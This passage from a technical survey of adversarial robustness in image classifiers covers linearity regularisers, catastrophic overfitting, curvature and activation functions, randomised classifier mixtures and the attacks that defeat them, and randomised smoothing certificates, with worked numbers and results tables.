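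The ordinary network's results also qualify the 2014 explanation. A single step along the tangent left it with only 38.0% accuracy, so the tangent is useful for finding attacks even here. But further steps could make the network misclassify nearly all the images it still classified correctly. An ordinary network is therefore much less linear near its data than a robust one.

### The local linearity regulariser

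CURE checks how the gradient changes at one nearby point. Qin and colleagues penalised the largest gap between the loss and its tangent anywhere in the budget, which is the quantity γ(ε, x) that they use to measure local linearity. Adding and subtracting the tangent gives, for every allowed change δ,

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\;\le\;|\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

An attacker can therefore raise the loss only through the slope or through the departure from the tangent. The training objective penalises both:

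$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_*^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big|,$$

where δ* is the change at which the tangent is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. Finding δ* takes an inner search, as in adversarial training, but a short search is enough.

On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, Qin and colleagues' regularised network reached 47.0% robust accuracy using two search steps per batch, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. It was also more accurate on unaltered images (72.7% compared with 69.2%) and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. They tested on only a thousand images, but chance would rarely produce a seven-point gap in a sample that size. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and the regularised network was much less accurate on unaltered images. Changes of that size are plainly visible and can look like parts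 of other objects, so Qin and colleagues question whether a classifier should be expected to withstand them.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best regularised network reached 52.81% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The regularised networks also lost less accuracy as attacks became stronger. In one comparison, switching to a stronger attack lowered accuracy by 2.18 percentage points for the regularised network and 5.64 for the adversarially trained one.

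Qin and colleagues also derive a more surprising result, which is that penalising γ can be enough without a separate penalty on the slope. The reason is easiest to see from the fact that cross-entropy loss can't be negative. Suppose that moving by δ raises the tangent by some amount. Moving by −δ lowers it by the same amount, but the true loss there is at least zero and lies within γ of the tangent. The slope can therefore contribute at most L(x) + γ, and for every change in the budget

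$$L(x+\delta)\;\le\;2L(x)+2\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

A network that gives the correct label more than half the probability classifies the image correctly, so a mistake requires a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the network gives the correct label 90% of the probability, its loss is about 0.1. With a γ of 0.1, the attacker can then raise the loss to 0.4 at most, which is too low for a mistake. This doesn't certify images in practice, because researchers estimate γ by searching for the worst point and may miss it. But it shows that a loss can't be low, linear across the budget and steep at the same time.

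### Catastrophic overfitting

An attacker who faces a linear loss needs only one step. Training against one-step attacks takes much less computation than training against multi-step attacks, but the network can learn to make the one-step attack fail without becoming robust.

Qin and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps, then tested each version with a strong attack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 0.0% after training with 1 or 2 steps and about 46% with 4, 8 or 16. During training, γ was around 10 for the one-step and two-step networks and around 0.1 for the others. The loss surface around one test image was jagged after one-step training and much smoother after eight-step training.

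FGSM training measures the loss at a single point, a full step from the image along the signs of the gradient. The network can lower the loss there by lowering it throughout the perturbation budget, or by curving the loss near the image so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. In the second case, the attack produces an easy example, so the training loss is very low and the network is in effect training on clean images. Adversarial examples still exist in other directions, which FGSM does not test.

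The change is often sudden, and researchers call it catastrophic overfitting. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked the gap between the loss and its tangent during training and found that the gap jumped when robust accuracy collapsed. Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 88.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 78.4% under FGSM and none under PGD. Judged by the FGSM figure alone, the network would look far more robust than any other adversarially trained network of its kind.

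Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in much finer detail. Measured once per epoch, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive checks. More frequent checks showed that the one-step attack and PGD first began to point in different directions. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Afterwards, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack was 86%, although a ten-step attack could easily defeat the network.

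Pan also asked why training doesn't undo the damage. He kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust through the collapse. He then measured loss and accuracy along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Because the loss changes so little, training does almost nothing to move the network back toward the robust weights.

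Many of the remedies try to keep the one-step attack effective during training. According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues found in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point could prevent the collapse, and de Jorge and colleagues later used larger random starts and stopped clipping the result to the budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a method of this kind that still collapsed in one of three runs with the ordinary FGSM step. Replacing that step with one suited to a different norm, which moves pixels with larger gradients further, gave 49.62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

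Li and Yu acted on the shape of the loss by penalising the gap between it and its tangent while training on one-step attacks. Their network reached 49.6% accuracy under PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.9% and 43.4% for adversarial training with seven PGD steps, which took more than three times as long per epoch. Linearity may not account for all of the gain, because Li and Yu also used a different loss function for the attack.

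The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) targets an earlier symptom. Before catastrophic overfitting sets in, the attack already lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. This can't happen when the loss is linear, because a step along the signs of the gradient then never lowers it. Adding a penalty on these examples prevented catastrophic overfitting with little extra computation.

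Pan's remedy instead resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on held-out images drops too far below its best value. Pan combined this with a training method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, that method collapsed in half of its runs without resets but in none of four runs with them, and with resets it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Resetting fails for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts as well.

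### Counting the linear pieces

All these measurements concern the loss at a few chosen points. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur instead followed the whole line from an image to its FGSM version and found every point where the network changes from one linear function to another.

A network's output can be almost linear along a path that crosses many linear pieces, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the path, weighting longer pieces more heavily. The average error was over 250%. By this measure, the tangent at the original image approximates an ordinary network poorly, even over the short distance to an adversarial example.

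That is strong evidence against taking the 2014 explanation literally, as a claim that the network is almost exactly linear over that distance. The tangent can still be useful to an attacker, because the gradient has one component for each input, and most of these can change a great deal while the slope along the attacker's path stays positive. FGSM had indeed fooled the network on the images tested.

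The same method showed that networks trained to be robust cross up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the input. This held for PGD training and especially for DiffAI, which trains a network to have provable bounds on its outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces help make a network robust, whether robustness reduces the number of pieces, or whether something else causes both. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) connects the density of bends near the data to how much the network's output varies across the input space, and suggests that this link might help explain robustness.

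### Reconciling the two claims about linearity

A network resists small changes if its output stays nearly constant around each image, which requires both a small slope and a small curvature. A linear model's score has no curvature but can still have a steep slope, as in the 2014 argument, where many small weights add up to a large shift in the score.

The bound on the shortest fooling change combines the two claims in one formula. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the score instead of the loss. For a linear classifier, ν is zero, and the bound becomes the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The pixel-summing classifier for striped images has a score of 0.16 and a weight vector of length 4, so a change of length 0.04, or 0.01 at each of the sixteen pixels, brings an image to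 the boundary. Making this classifier more curved would not help unless it also became less steep relative to its score.

A linear score also doesn't guarantee a linear loss. Multiplying the pixel-summing score by 1,000 gives a vertical image a loss of almost zero. Darkening every pixel by 0.02 then raises the loss to 160, although the tangent at the original image predicts no rise, so γ is about 160 even though the score is perfectly linear. With the original scale, γ is only about 0.013, but the loss on the clean image is already 0.62, close to the 0.69 at which the label flips. The bound 2L(x) + 2γ allows a loss of up to 1.26, so it doesn't rule out a label flip.

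For the stripe detector, the clean loss is about 0.12 and γ about 0.0003 at the same budget of 0.02. The loss can't exceed about 0.25 anywhere within that budget, so the label can't change. The detector relies on nonlinear units for this, and Goodfellow and colleagues were right that a robust network needs nonlinearity somewhere. But the later measurements contradict the idea that a robust network needs more nonlinearity close to the data.

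### Does low curvature cause robustness?

With CURE, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went beyond correlation. They changed the training to reduce curvature, and robustness rose. Qin and colleagues ran a similar test, setting the slope penalty to zero and training with only two search steps, which is too few for ordinary adversarial training. The network still had 44.50% robust accuracy under their strongest attack.

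Both experiments changed the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. Because cross-entropy can't be negative, a network with a low loss and a small γ must also have a limited slope. The experiments therefore show that flattening the loss produces robustness, but not how much of the effect comes from reducing curvature. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, 2022) reports some robustness without adversarial training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of curvature either. Its networks use a smoother activation function to reduce curvature and a normalisation layer that limits how steep the network can be.

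Catastrophic overfitting gives better evidence for one causal route, in which high curvature makes a low-compute attack fail during training and the network then stops learning to be robust. In Pan's measurements, the attack directions diverged before robust accuracy fell. In the 2025 thesis, suppressing the abnormal examples prevented the collapse. But this route depends on training with a weak attack, so it does not imply that an already robust network would benefit from lower curvature.

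Changing the activation function is one way to investigate that question, because it alters the network's curvature without altering the training objective. Singla and colleagues show that, in a two-layer network, the Hessian of the score with respect to the input is proportional to the second derivative of the activation function. They trained ResNet-18 adversarially with several activation functions and confirmed that those with a higher peak second derivative gave larger Hessian eigenvalues. The table shows their results at a budget of 8/255. The second derivatives follow from the functions' formulas. Robust accuracy is for the best version saved during training, and the gap is the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images at the end of training.

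| Activation | Peak second derivative | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 49.41% | 7.24 points | 25.82% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 49.62% | 7.82 points | 25.88% |
| GeLU | 0.80 | 50.15% | 16.14 points | 26.33% |
| LiSHT | 2 | 50.31% | 45.06 points | 22.48% |
| ReLU | none (sharp corner) | 51.06% | 33.21 points | 25.91% |

Low curvature clearly reduced robust overfitting, in which an adversarially trained network keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. Robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and also occurs with strong training attacks. But low curvature did not raise the best robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy of the smooth activation functions rose slightly with curvature, and ReLU's was the highest. Singla and colleagues' suggestion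 that high activation curvature lowers robustness fits the overfitting results much better than the best accuracies.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a much wider range. They used families of smooth functions with an adjustable parameter α. The simplest is

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),$$

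which has a peak second derivative of α/4 and approaches ReLU as α grows. They varied α from 1 to 50 in three such families and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Robustness rose with the peak second derivative at first, was highest between about 4 and 10, and then fell. The pattern held for two network sizes, three kinds of adversarial training, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All of Singla and colleagues' smooth functions lie below that peak, which would explain why the more curved ones did slightly better on CIFAR-10, though not why LiSHT did so badly on CIFAR-100.

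Yu and colleagues did not find the best results at the lowest setting, which suggests that lower curvature does not always make a network more robust. They attribute the rise to expressive power, since a network of nearly linear units can't represent a complicated enough function. The stripe detector is a small example of the same problem. Because of the cost, they trained each network only once, so small differences may be noise. Increasing α also makes a unit better at suppressing negative inputs, which might account for some of the improvement.

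Yu and colleagues explain the fall beyond 10 by a Hessian with respect to the network's weights, not its input, which describes how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, had found that networks with flatter losses in this sense tend to be more robust on new images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that training that limits curvature in the weights also limits curvature in the input. The paper aims to keep explanations of a network's answers stable, rather than to keep the answers correct.

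In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured a third kind of curvature, which is how sharply an image classifier's internal representation turns from one video frame to the next. Adversarially trained networks followed straighter paths than ordinary ones, and among those trained on CIFAR-10, straighter paths went with higher accuracy under attack. Networks built to withstand other kinds of image corruption showed no such straightening. These results link straightness to adversarial robustness in particular, but Harrington and colleagues did not test whether straightening the paths directly would make networks more robust.

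## When randomness helps in theory: mixtures of classifiers and smoothing, 2019 to 2026

EOT defeated the random defences of 2017 and 2018 because a single change to an image fooled nearly all of their random draws. If no such change exists, an attacker who must choose one altered image before the defender draws a classifier can't be sure of success. Several groups have since worked out when this uncertainty makes a classifier more robust and when a deterministic classifier would be just as robust. Others used random noise to build averaged classifiers with provable robustness, and their proofs don't depend on the attacker's uncertainty.

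### Choosing the input before the draw

A mixture of classifiers draws one of them, h, at random to answer each query. For an image x with label y, a white-box attacker, who knows the odds but not the draw, looks for the change that makes an error most likely:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\Pr_{h}\big[h(x+\delta)\ne y\big].$$

The average of this quantity over all images is the adversarial risk, which equals one minus the robust accuracy. An attacker who saw the draw first would pick a separate change for each h and do at least as well.

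Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both label an image correctly. Within the attacker's budget, one change to the image fools A and another fools B, but no single change fools both. Either classifier used alone always fails under attack. If the defender picks between them at random with equal probability, the attacker has to guess which one will be used, and the answer is right half the time. Uneven odds help the attacker, who can target the more likely classifier. If the defender picks A 70% of the time and B 30%, the answer is right only 30% of the time.

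If a single change fools both A and B, the attacker uses it and the draw gains nothing.

Suppose we add a third classifier, C, with its own weak point, and no change fools more than one of the three. A random draw is then right two times in three, while a majority vote is always right because at most one of the three votes is wrong. Both methods protect because the classifiers have different weak points, but the vote protects better.

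A vote between two classifiers can tie, but a fixed rule can settle the tie without a random draw. If the labels are "vertical" and "horizontal", the defender could answer "vertical" whenever A or B does. In the two-classifier example, this rule withstands every attack on a vertical image, but it does worse on horizontal images, where fooling either classifier is enough. Whether a fixed rule can match the draw therefore depends on the whole dataset and on which rules the defender may use.

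### Mixtures against an attacker with costs

In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that, with two classes, a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier, but their attacker is unusual because it is penalised for altering inputs. In one version, the attacker maximises the error rate minus λ times the fraction of inputs it alters, where λ is between 0 and 1.

They first show that this game has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies, so whatever classifier and attack the two sides choose, at least one can gain by switching. Without the penalty, there can be a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input as far as possible towards the decision boundary and the defender cannot do better by moving the boundary.

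The second theorem concerns a mixture of two classifiers. The first, h₁, is any deterministic classifier, and the second, h₂, is the best classifier for data altered by the attacker's best attack on h₁. Drawing h₁ with probability p and h₂ otherwise gives a lower penalised risk than h₁ alone, as long as p is below 1 and above both λ and 1 − λ.

These conditions show why the mixture helps. Suppose λ, the attacker's penalty for changing an input, is 0.3 and p is 0.8. Against h₁ alone, an attack on an input near the boundary gains the attacker 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Under the mixture, h₂ classifies the altered input correctly, so the attack gains only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The attacker can also push inputs that were safe under h₁ alone into regions where only h₂ is wrong, but such an attack succeeds 20% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.3, so it isn't worth making. Without a penalty, λ would be 0 and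 p would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The theorem therefore gives no result for the usual attacker in image research, who faces no penalty for a change within the budget. The 2008 spam experiment likewise relied on a penalty for each change the spammer made.

Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture of two networks. They trained one adversarially and the other on adversarial examples made for the first, then chose the first with probability 0.8. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, they reported 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

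### When both sides can randomise

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. They assumed that the loss is bounded and non-negative and satisfies a mild continuity condition. With two classes, a loss that counts errors meets these assumptions for neural networks with continuous activation functions.

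They prove that the best achievable risk is then the same whether the defender first chooses a mixture that the attacker sees, or the attacker first commits to a random attack that the defender sees. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist, but exact ones may not, because the defender may be able to get as close as desired to the best risk without reaching it. The attacker needs to randomise only when committing first, since randomising gains nothing against a known mixture.

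This theorem guarantees only that the best mixture is at least as good as every deterministic classifier, not that it is better than all of them. The guarantee is obvious, since a deterministic classifier is a mixture containing one classifier.

Their opening example shows how much the benefit of randomness depends on the classifiers it is compared with. Half of the data are negative and lie at 0 on a number line. The rest are positive, split equally between −1 and 1, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels points left of −½ as positive, and the other labels points right of ½ as positive. Under attack, each is wrong on every point. Choosing between them with equal probability is still wrong on every positive point, but wrong on each negative point only half the time, so the adversarial risk is ¾.

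The draw has a lower adversarial risk than either of the classifiers it uses. However, a classifier that always answers "negative" has a still lower risk of ½. It is equally simple, since it can have the same form as the second classifier, with the threshold moved from ½ to 10.

### Why averaging the loss missed attacks

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that Pinot and colleagues had tested their mixture with an attack that can fail even when the mixture is easy to fool. The attack was PGD on the average loss of the two networks, which is EOT with the average computed exactly.

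For example, suppose a defence chooses with equal probability between two linear classifiers with unit-length weights. Their decision boundaries are perpendicular, each at a distance of 0.9 from an input, and the attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of 1. Moving straight towards either boundary crosses it, which fools half of the draws. The gradient of the average loss points diagonally between the two boundaries. A move of length 1 in that direction brings the input only 0.71 closer to each, so it fools neither classifier. It still gives a higher average loss, 0.60 compared with 0.54, because it makes both classifiers unsure.

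Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, works on one classifier at a time, starting with the one the defender draws most often. For each classifier, it uses a linear approximation of the scores to estimate the shortest way across the decision boundary, adds this direction to the current change, and keeps the result if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for mixtures of linear two-class classifiers that all label the input correctly, ARC finds an adversarial change whenever one exists.

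They retrained Pinot and colleagues' mixtures and attacked them with both methods. The budget was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | One adversarially trained network | Mixture, PGD on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
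| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The mixtures were less robust than a single network, although they had first appeared more robust. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of choosing each network in the ResNet-20 mixture, using the adversarially trained network alone always worked best against ARC. Restarting PGD from ten random points didn't reveal the problem. Measured accuracy rose slightly, to 62.95%, because restarts select the change with the highest average loss, not the one most likely to fool the randomly chosen network.

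They also tested three networks trained to have different weak points. Each network was fooled by attacks on itself but was about 87% accurate on attacks made for the other two. These networks look like the three classifiers in the earlier example, where a random draw is right two times in three, but under ARC a random draw among them was right only 14.88% of the time. An attack designed for one network rarely fools the others, but an attacker who aims at all three can often find a change that fools them all.

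A short calculation would have cast doubt on the original robust accuracy of 55%. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that an attacker can fool the second network in these mixtures on every image. By Pinot and colleagues' figures, an attacker can fool an adversarially trained network on at least 58% of images. Under attack, the mixture therefore errs at least 80% of the time on those images and at least 20% on the others. Its overall error rate is at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2, or about 55%, so its robust accuracy can't exceed about 45%.

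### When a draw beats its members

For two classifiers, the 2023 paper gives an exact condition. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks, and let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. An even draw then has a risk of

$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q),$$

which is lower than both η₁ and η₂ exactly when q is greater than the difference between them. Otherwise the defender should just use the better classifier. If both have a risk of 50% and q is 10%, the draw lowers the risk to 45%. If the risks are 50% and 70%, the draw helps only if q exceeds 20%. No other odds can be the single best choice, so a careful search for the ideal odds, such as 90 to 10, is pointless with two classifiers.

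Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extend this to any number of classifiers, including the infinitely many that result from adding noise to the input or the weights. For each input, they compare two quantities. One is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with a change made specially for it. The other is the highest probability of error that the attacker can cause with a single change. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which a player wins by being hard to predict. The adversarial risk of a mixture is then

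$$\text{average risk of its members}\;-\;\text{average gap}.$$

The gap is ½ for A and B when they have separate weak points, 0 when they share one, and ⅔ for the three classifiers.

A mixture is therefore never worse than the average of its members, but it beats the best one only if the gap between the mixture and that average makes up for the weaker members. This gap tends to be small in practice because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that a mixture of four classifiers with the same risk η has a risk of at least η/4. Four networks with 49% robust accuracy each could thus reach at most about 87% as a mixture. Their mixture of four ResNet-18 networks trained together, the first of them adversarially trained to 48.72% on CIFAR-10, reached 52.13% against ARC. A mixture of networks adversarially trained from different random starting points reached 51.43%.

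### The deterministic alternative

These conditions compare a mixture with its own members. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also compare it with deterministic classifiers built from the mixture, and show that with two classes, at least one of those classifiers always does at least as well as the mixture.

The reason takes only a few lines to see. Call the labels 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the probability that the mixture answers 1. Every threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier, which answers 1 when p(x) is greater than t. If the true label is 1, the attacker wants to make p as low as possible. That is the best attack on the mixture, and also on the deterministic classifier for every threshold. If the true label is 0, the attacker wants p as high as possible, again whatever the threshold. The risks therefore average out exactly:

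$$\text{risk of the mixture}=\int_0^1 \big(\text{risk with threshold } t\big)\,dt.$$

An average can't be lower than everything in it, so at least one threshold gives a risk no higher than the mixture's.

On the number line, the even draw outputs "positive" with probability ½ below −½ and above ½, and with probability 0 in between. Thresholding this probability at any value below ½ gives a classifier that is wrong on every point under attack, a risk of 1. Thresholding at ½ or more gives the classifier that always outputs "negative", with a risk of ½. The risk of the draw is the average of these two risks, ¾.

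However, the thresholded classifier may not belong to the family the defender started with. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points, one carrying half of the data and the others a sixth each. No linear classifier has an adversarial risk below ⅓, but choosing between two linear classifiers with equal probability gives a risk of ¼. Thresholding this mixture gives two deterministic rules, one that answers 1 when either classifier does and one that answers 1 only when both do. Neither rule has to be linear. At least one must have a risk of ¼ or less, and because a deterministic classifier's risk here is always a multiple of ⅙, that rule's risk is at most ⅙. If a family already contains every such combination of its members, mixing them brings no advantage.

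This removes the apparent conflict between the theorems. Pinot and colleagues' mixture beats any deterministic classifier because their attacker is penalised for changing inputs, and the threshold argument fails for that attacker. Suppose an attack carries a penalty of 0.3 and can lower the probability of the right answer only from 1 to 0.8. The attacker gains 0.2 against the mixture, which is less than the penalty, but gains either 0 or 1 against a thresholded classifier, and a gain of 1 exceeds the penalty. Meunier and colleagues show that good mixtures exist and leave open whether a deterministic classifier could match them. The conditions for two or more classifiers assume a fixed set of members and allow no combinations of them.

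A practical reason to prefer a random draw is that it runs only one member for each prediction, whereas a vote or an average runs every member. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparison on CIFAR-10, an averaged ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had 52.15% robust accuracy, nearly the same as the random draw's 52.13%, but needed four times as much computation. A classifier that averages its members' scores can also be less robust than its worst member, which is never true of a random draw.

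With three or more classes, a single threshold no longer describes every decision, and a random classifier can beat every deterministic one. For example, suppose three equally common inputs with different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and an attacker can move each by up to 1.1. The attacker can bring any two inputs to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must misclassify at least one of the two there, so it can protect at most one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least ⅔. Wherever two inputs can meet, a random classifier can choose between their labels with equal probability. It then classifies each input correctly at least half the time, and its risk is ½.

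Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study multiclass problems with discrete data, and conclude that randomisation can play a crucial role in them. The triangle also shows that randomisation helps only in special circumstances, where the attacker can make inputs from different classes coincide. If every pair of classes is more than twice the budget apart, a deterministic classifier can in principle be right on every input under attack, though training might not find it.

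### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier f into an averaged classifier g, which returns the label that f most often gives to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise ξ is Gaussian and independent for each pixel value, with standard deviation σ. Cao and Gong's region-based classifier of 2017 used a similar vote but had no proof of robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, credit Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues with the first proof. Lecuyer's group used inequalities from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of protecting personal data, and trained the first ImageNet classifier with certified robustness, a guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the answer. Cohen and colleagues then found the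 largest radius that anyone can guarantee for Gaussian noise.

Suppose f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least $p_A$, and gives each other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then g answers A for every altered image within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

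The proof for two classes goes as follows.

1. When the attacker adds a change δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ but keeps its shape.
2. Many different classifiers would give label A to a share $p_A$ of the original cloud. The one that does worst on the shifted cloud is linear, with its boundary at right angles to δ. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.
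3. Even that worst classifier gives label A to a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of the shifted cloud. This stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

In the example, a change of length 0.3 at worst lowers the share of correctly classified noisy copies from 90% to 75%. The majority vote doesn't change until the share falls to 50%, which requires a length of at least 0.64.

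The proof holds for any f, even one as jagged as the winner-takes-all networks. The attacker averaged over Gaussian noise against those networks, whereas in smoothing the defender does the averaging and answers from the result, which has no jumps that could hide an adversarial example. The survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes the effect as smoothing out jagged parts of the decision boundary.

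Smoothing can't help every classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves it unchanged. For example, the striped images are 0.04 from the pixel-summing classifier's boundary in Euclidean distance. With σ = 0.5, about 53% of noisy copies of a vertical image get the right label, and the formula certifies a radius of exactly 0.04, the same distance as before smoothing.

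### Why the draws need not be secret

A mixture protects an image only while the attacker doesn't know which classifier was drawn. The smoothing guarantee applies to g, which depends on the noise distribution, not on any particular sample, so an attacker who knows f, σ and the whole method still can't change g's prediction within the certified radius.

Answering from a single noisy copy would give a much weaker guarantee. In the example, the classifier errs on a single copy 10% of the time with no attack and could err half the time under an attack at the edge of the radius.

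In practice, nobody can compute g exactly, so the defender uses a limited number of draws. If the defender reused the same 100 noise patterns for every query and the attacker knew them, the attacker might find an image on which those patterns gave the wrong majority. With enough draws, the defender could publish the noise patterns and still reuse them for every query. On an image for which at least 60% of all possible draws give the right label, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong vote over n draws to $e^{-0.02n}$. There are $256^{3072}$, or about $e^{17035}$, possible CIFAR-10 images, so with 860,000 draws, the chance that the vote is wrong on even one image of this kind is below $e^{-165}$.

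*Distributional Adversarial Loss* shows how to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input, while keeping the original classifier's performance. The same approach works for the procedure that computes the certificates.

### What smoothing costs

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of claiming too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the hardware of the time. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and with 100 it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image.

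The largest radius that can be certified grows slowly with the number of draws. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, a sample can't prove that $p_A$ is exactly 1. At the same confidence, 100 unanimous draws certify a radius of at most about 1.5σ, and 100,000 certify at most about 3.8σ.

A smoothed classifier also has to abstain when the vote is too close. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can alter an image until the vote is nearly tied, so that the classifier abstains.

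More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| Certified radius (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change a single pixel value by the full range of 255, or a thousand values by 8 each. The noise is far larger than either change, with a typical length of about 194 on a 224-by-224 colour image when σ = 0.5.

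Ordinary networks are not trained on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on images with noise of the same strength. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing, which avoids training from scratch by using a separate model to clean up the noisy copy before an existing classifier labels it. Other researchers improved on the 2019 certificates by adding adversarial training or choosing the noise level more carefully. According to *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, smoothing was still the leading method for certifying image classifiers under the ℓ2 norm in 2024. Researchers later applied voting over random copies to language models, where the copies are altered prompts.

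Certificates are much weaker under the ℓ∞ norm, which most of the attacks described so far use. If all $d$ pixel values change by $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean length of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. For a budget of 8/255, this is 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on a 224-by-224 colour image, which is four times the largest radius in the table. If every pixel value may change, a certified radius of 0.5 on such an image guarantees the answer only for changes of up to a third of one brightness level per value.

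No calculation from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone can extend the guarantee beyond R, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for any longer change, some base classifier with the same two probabilities would give the wrong answer after smoothing. A stronger ℓ∞ certificate therefore needs more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise. Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019 that other noise distributions would suit other norms, and later researchers have used such distributions to certify regions of other shapes.

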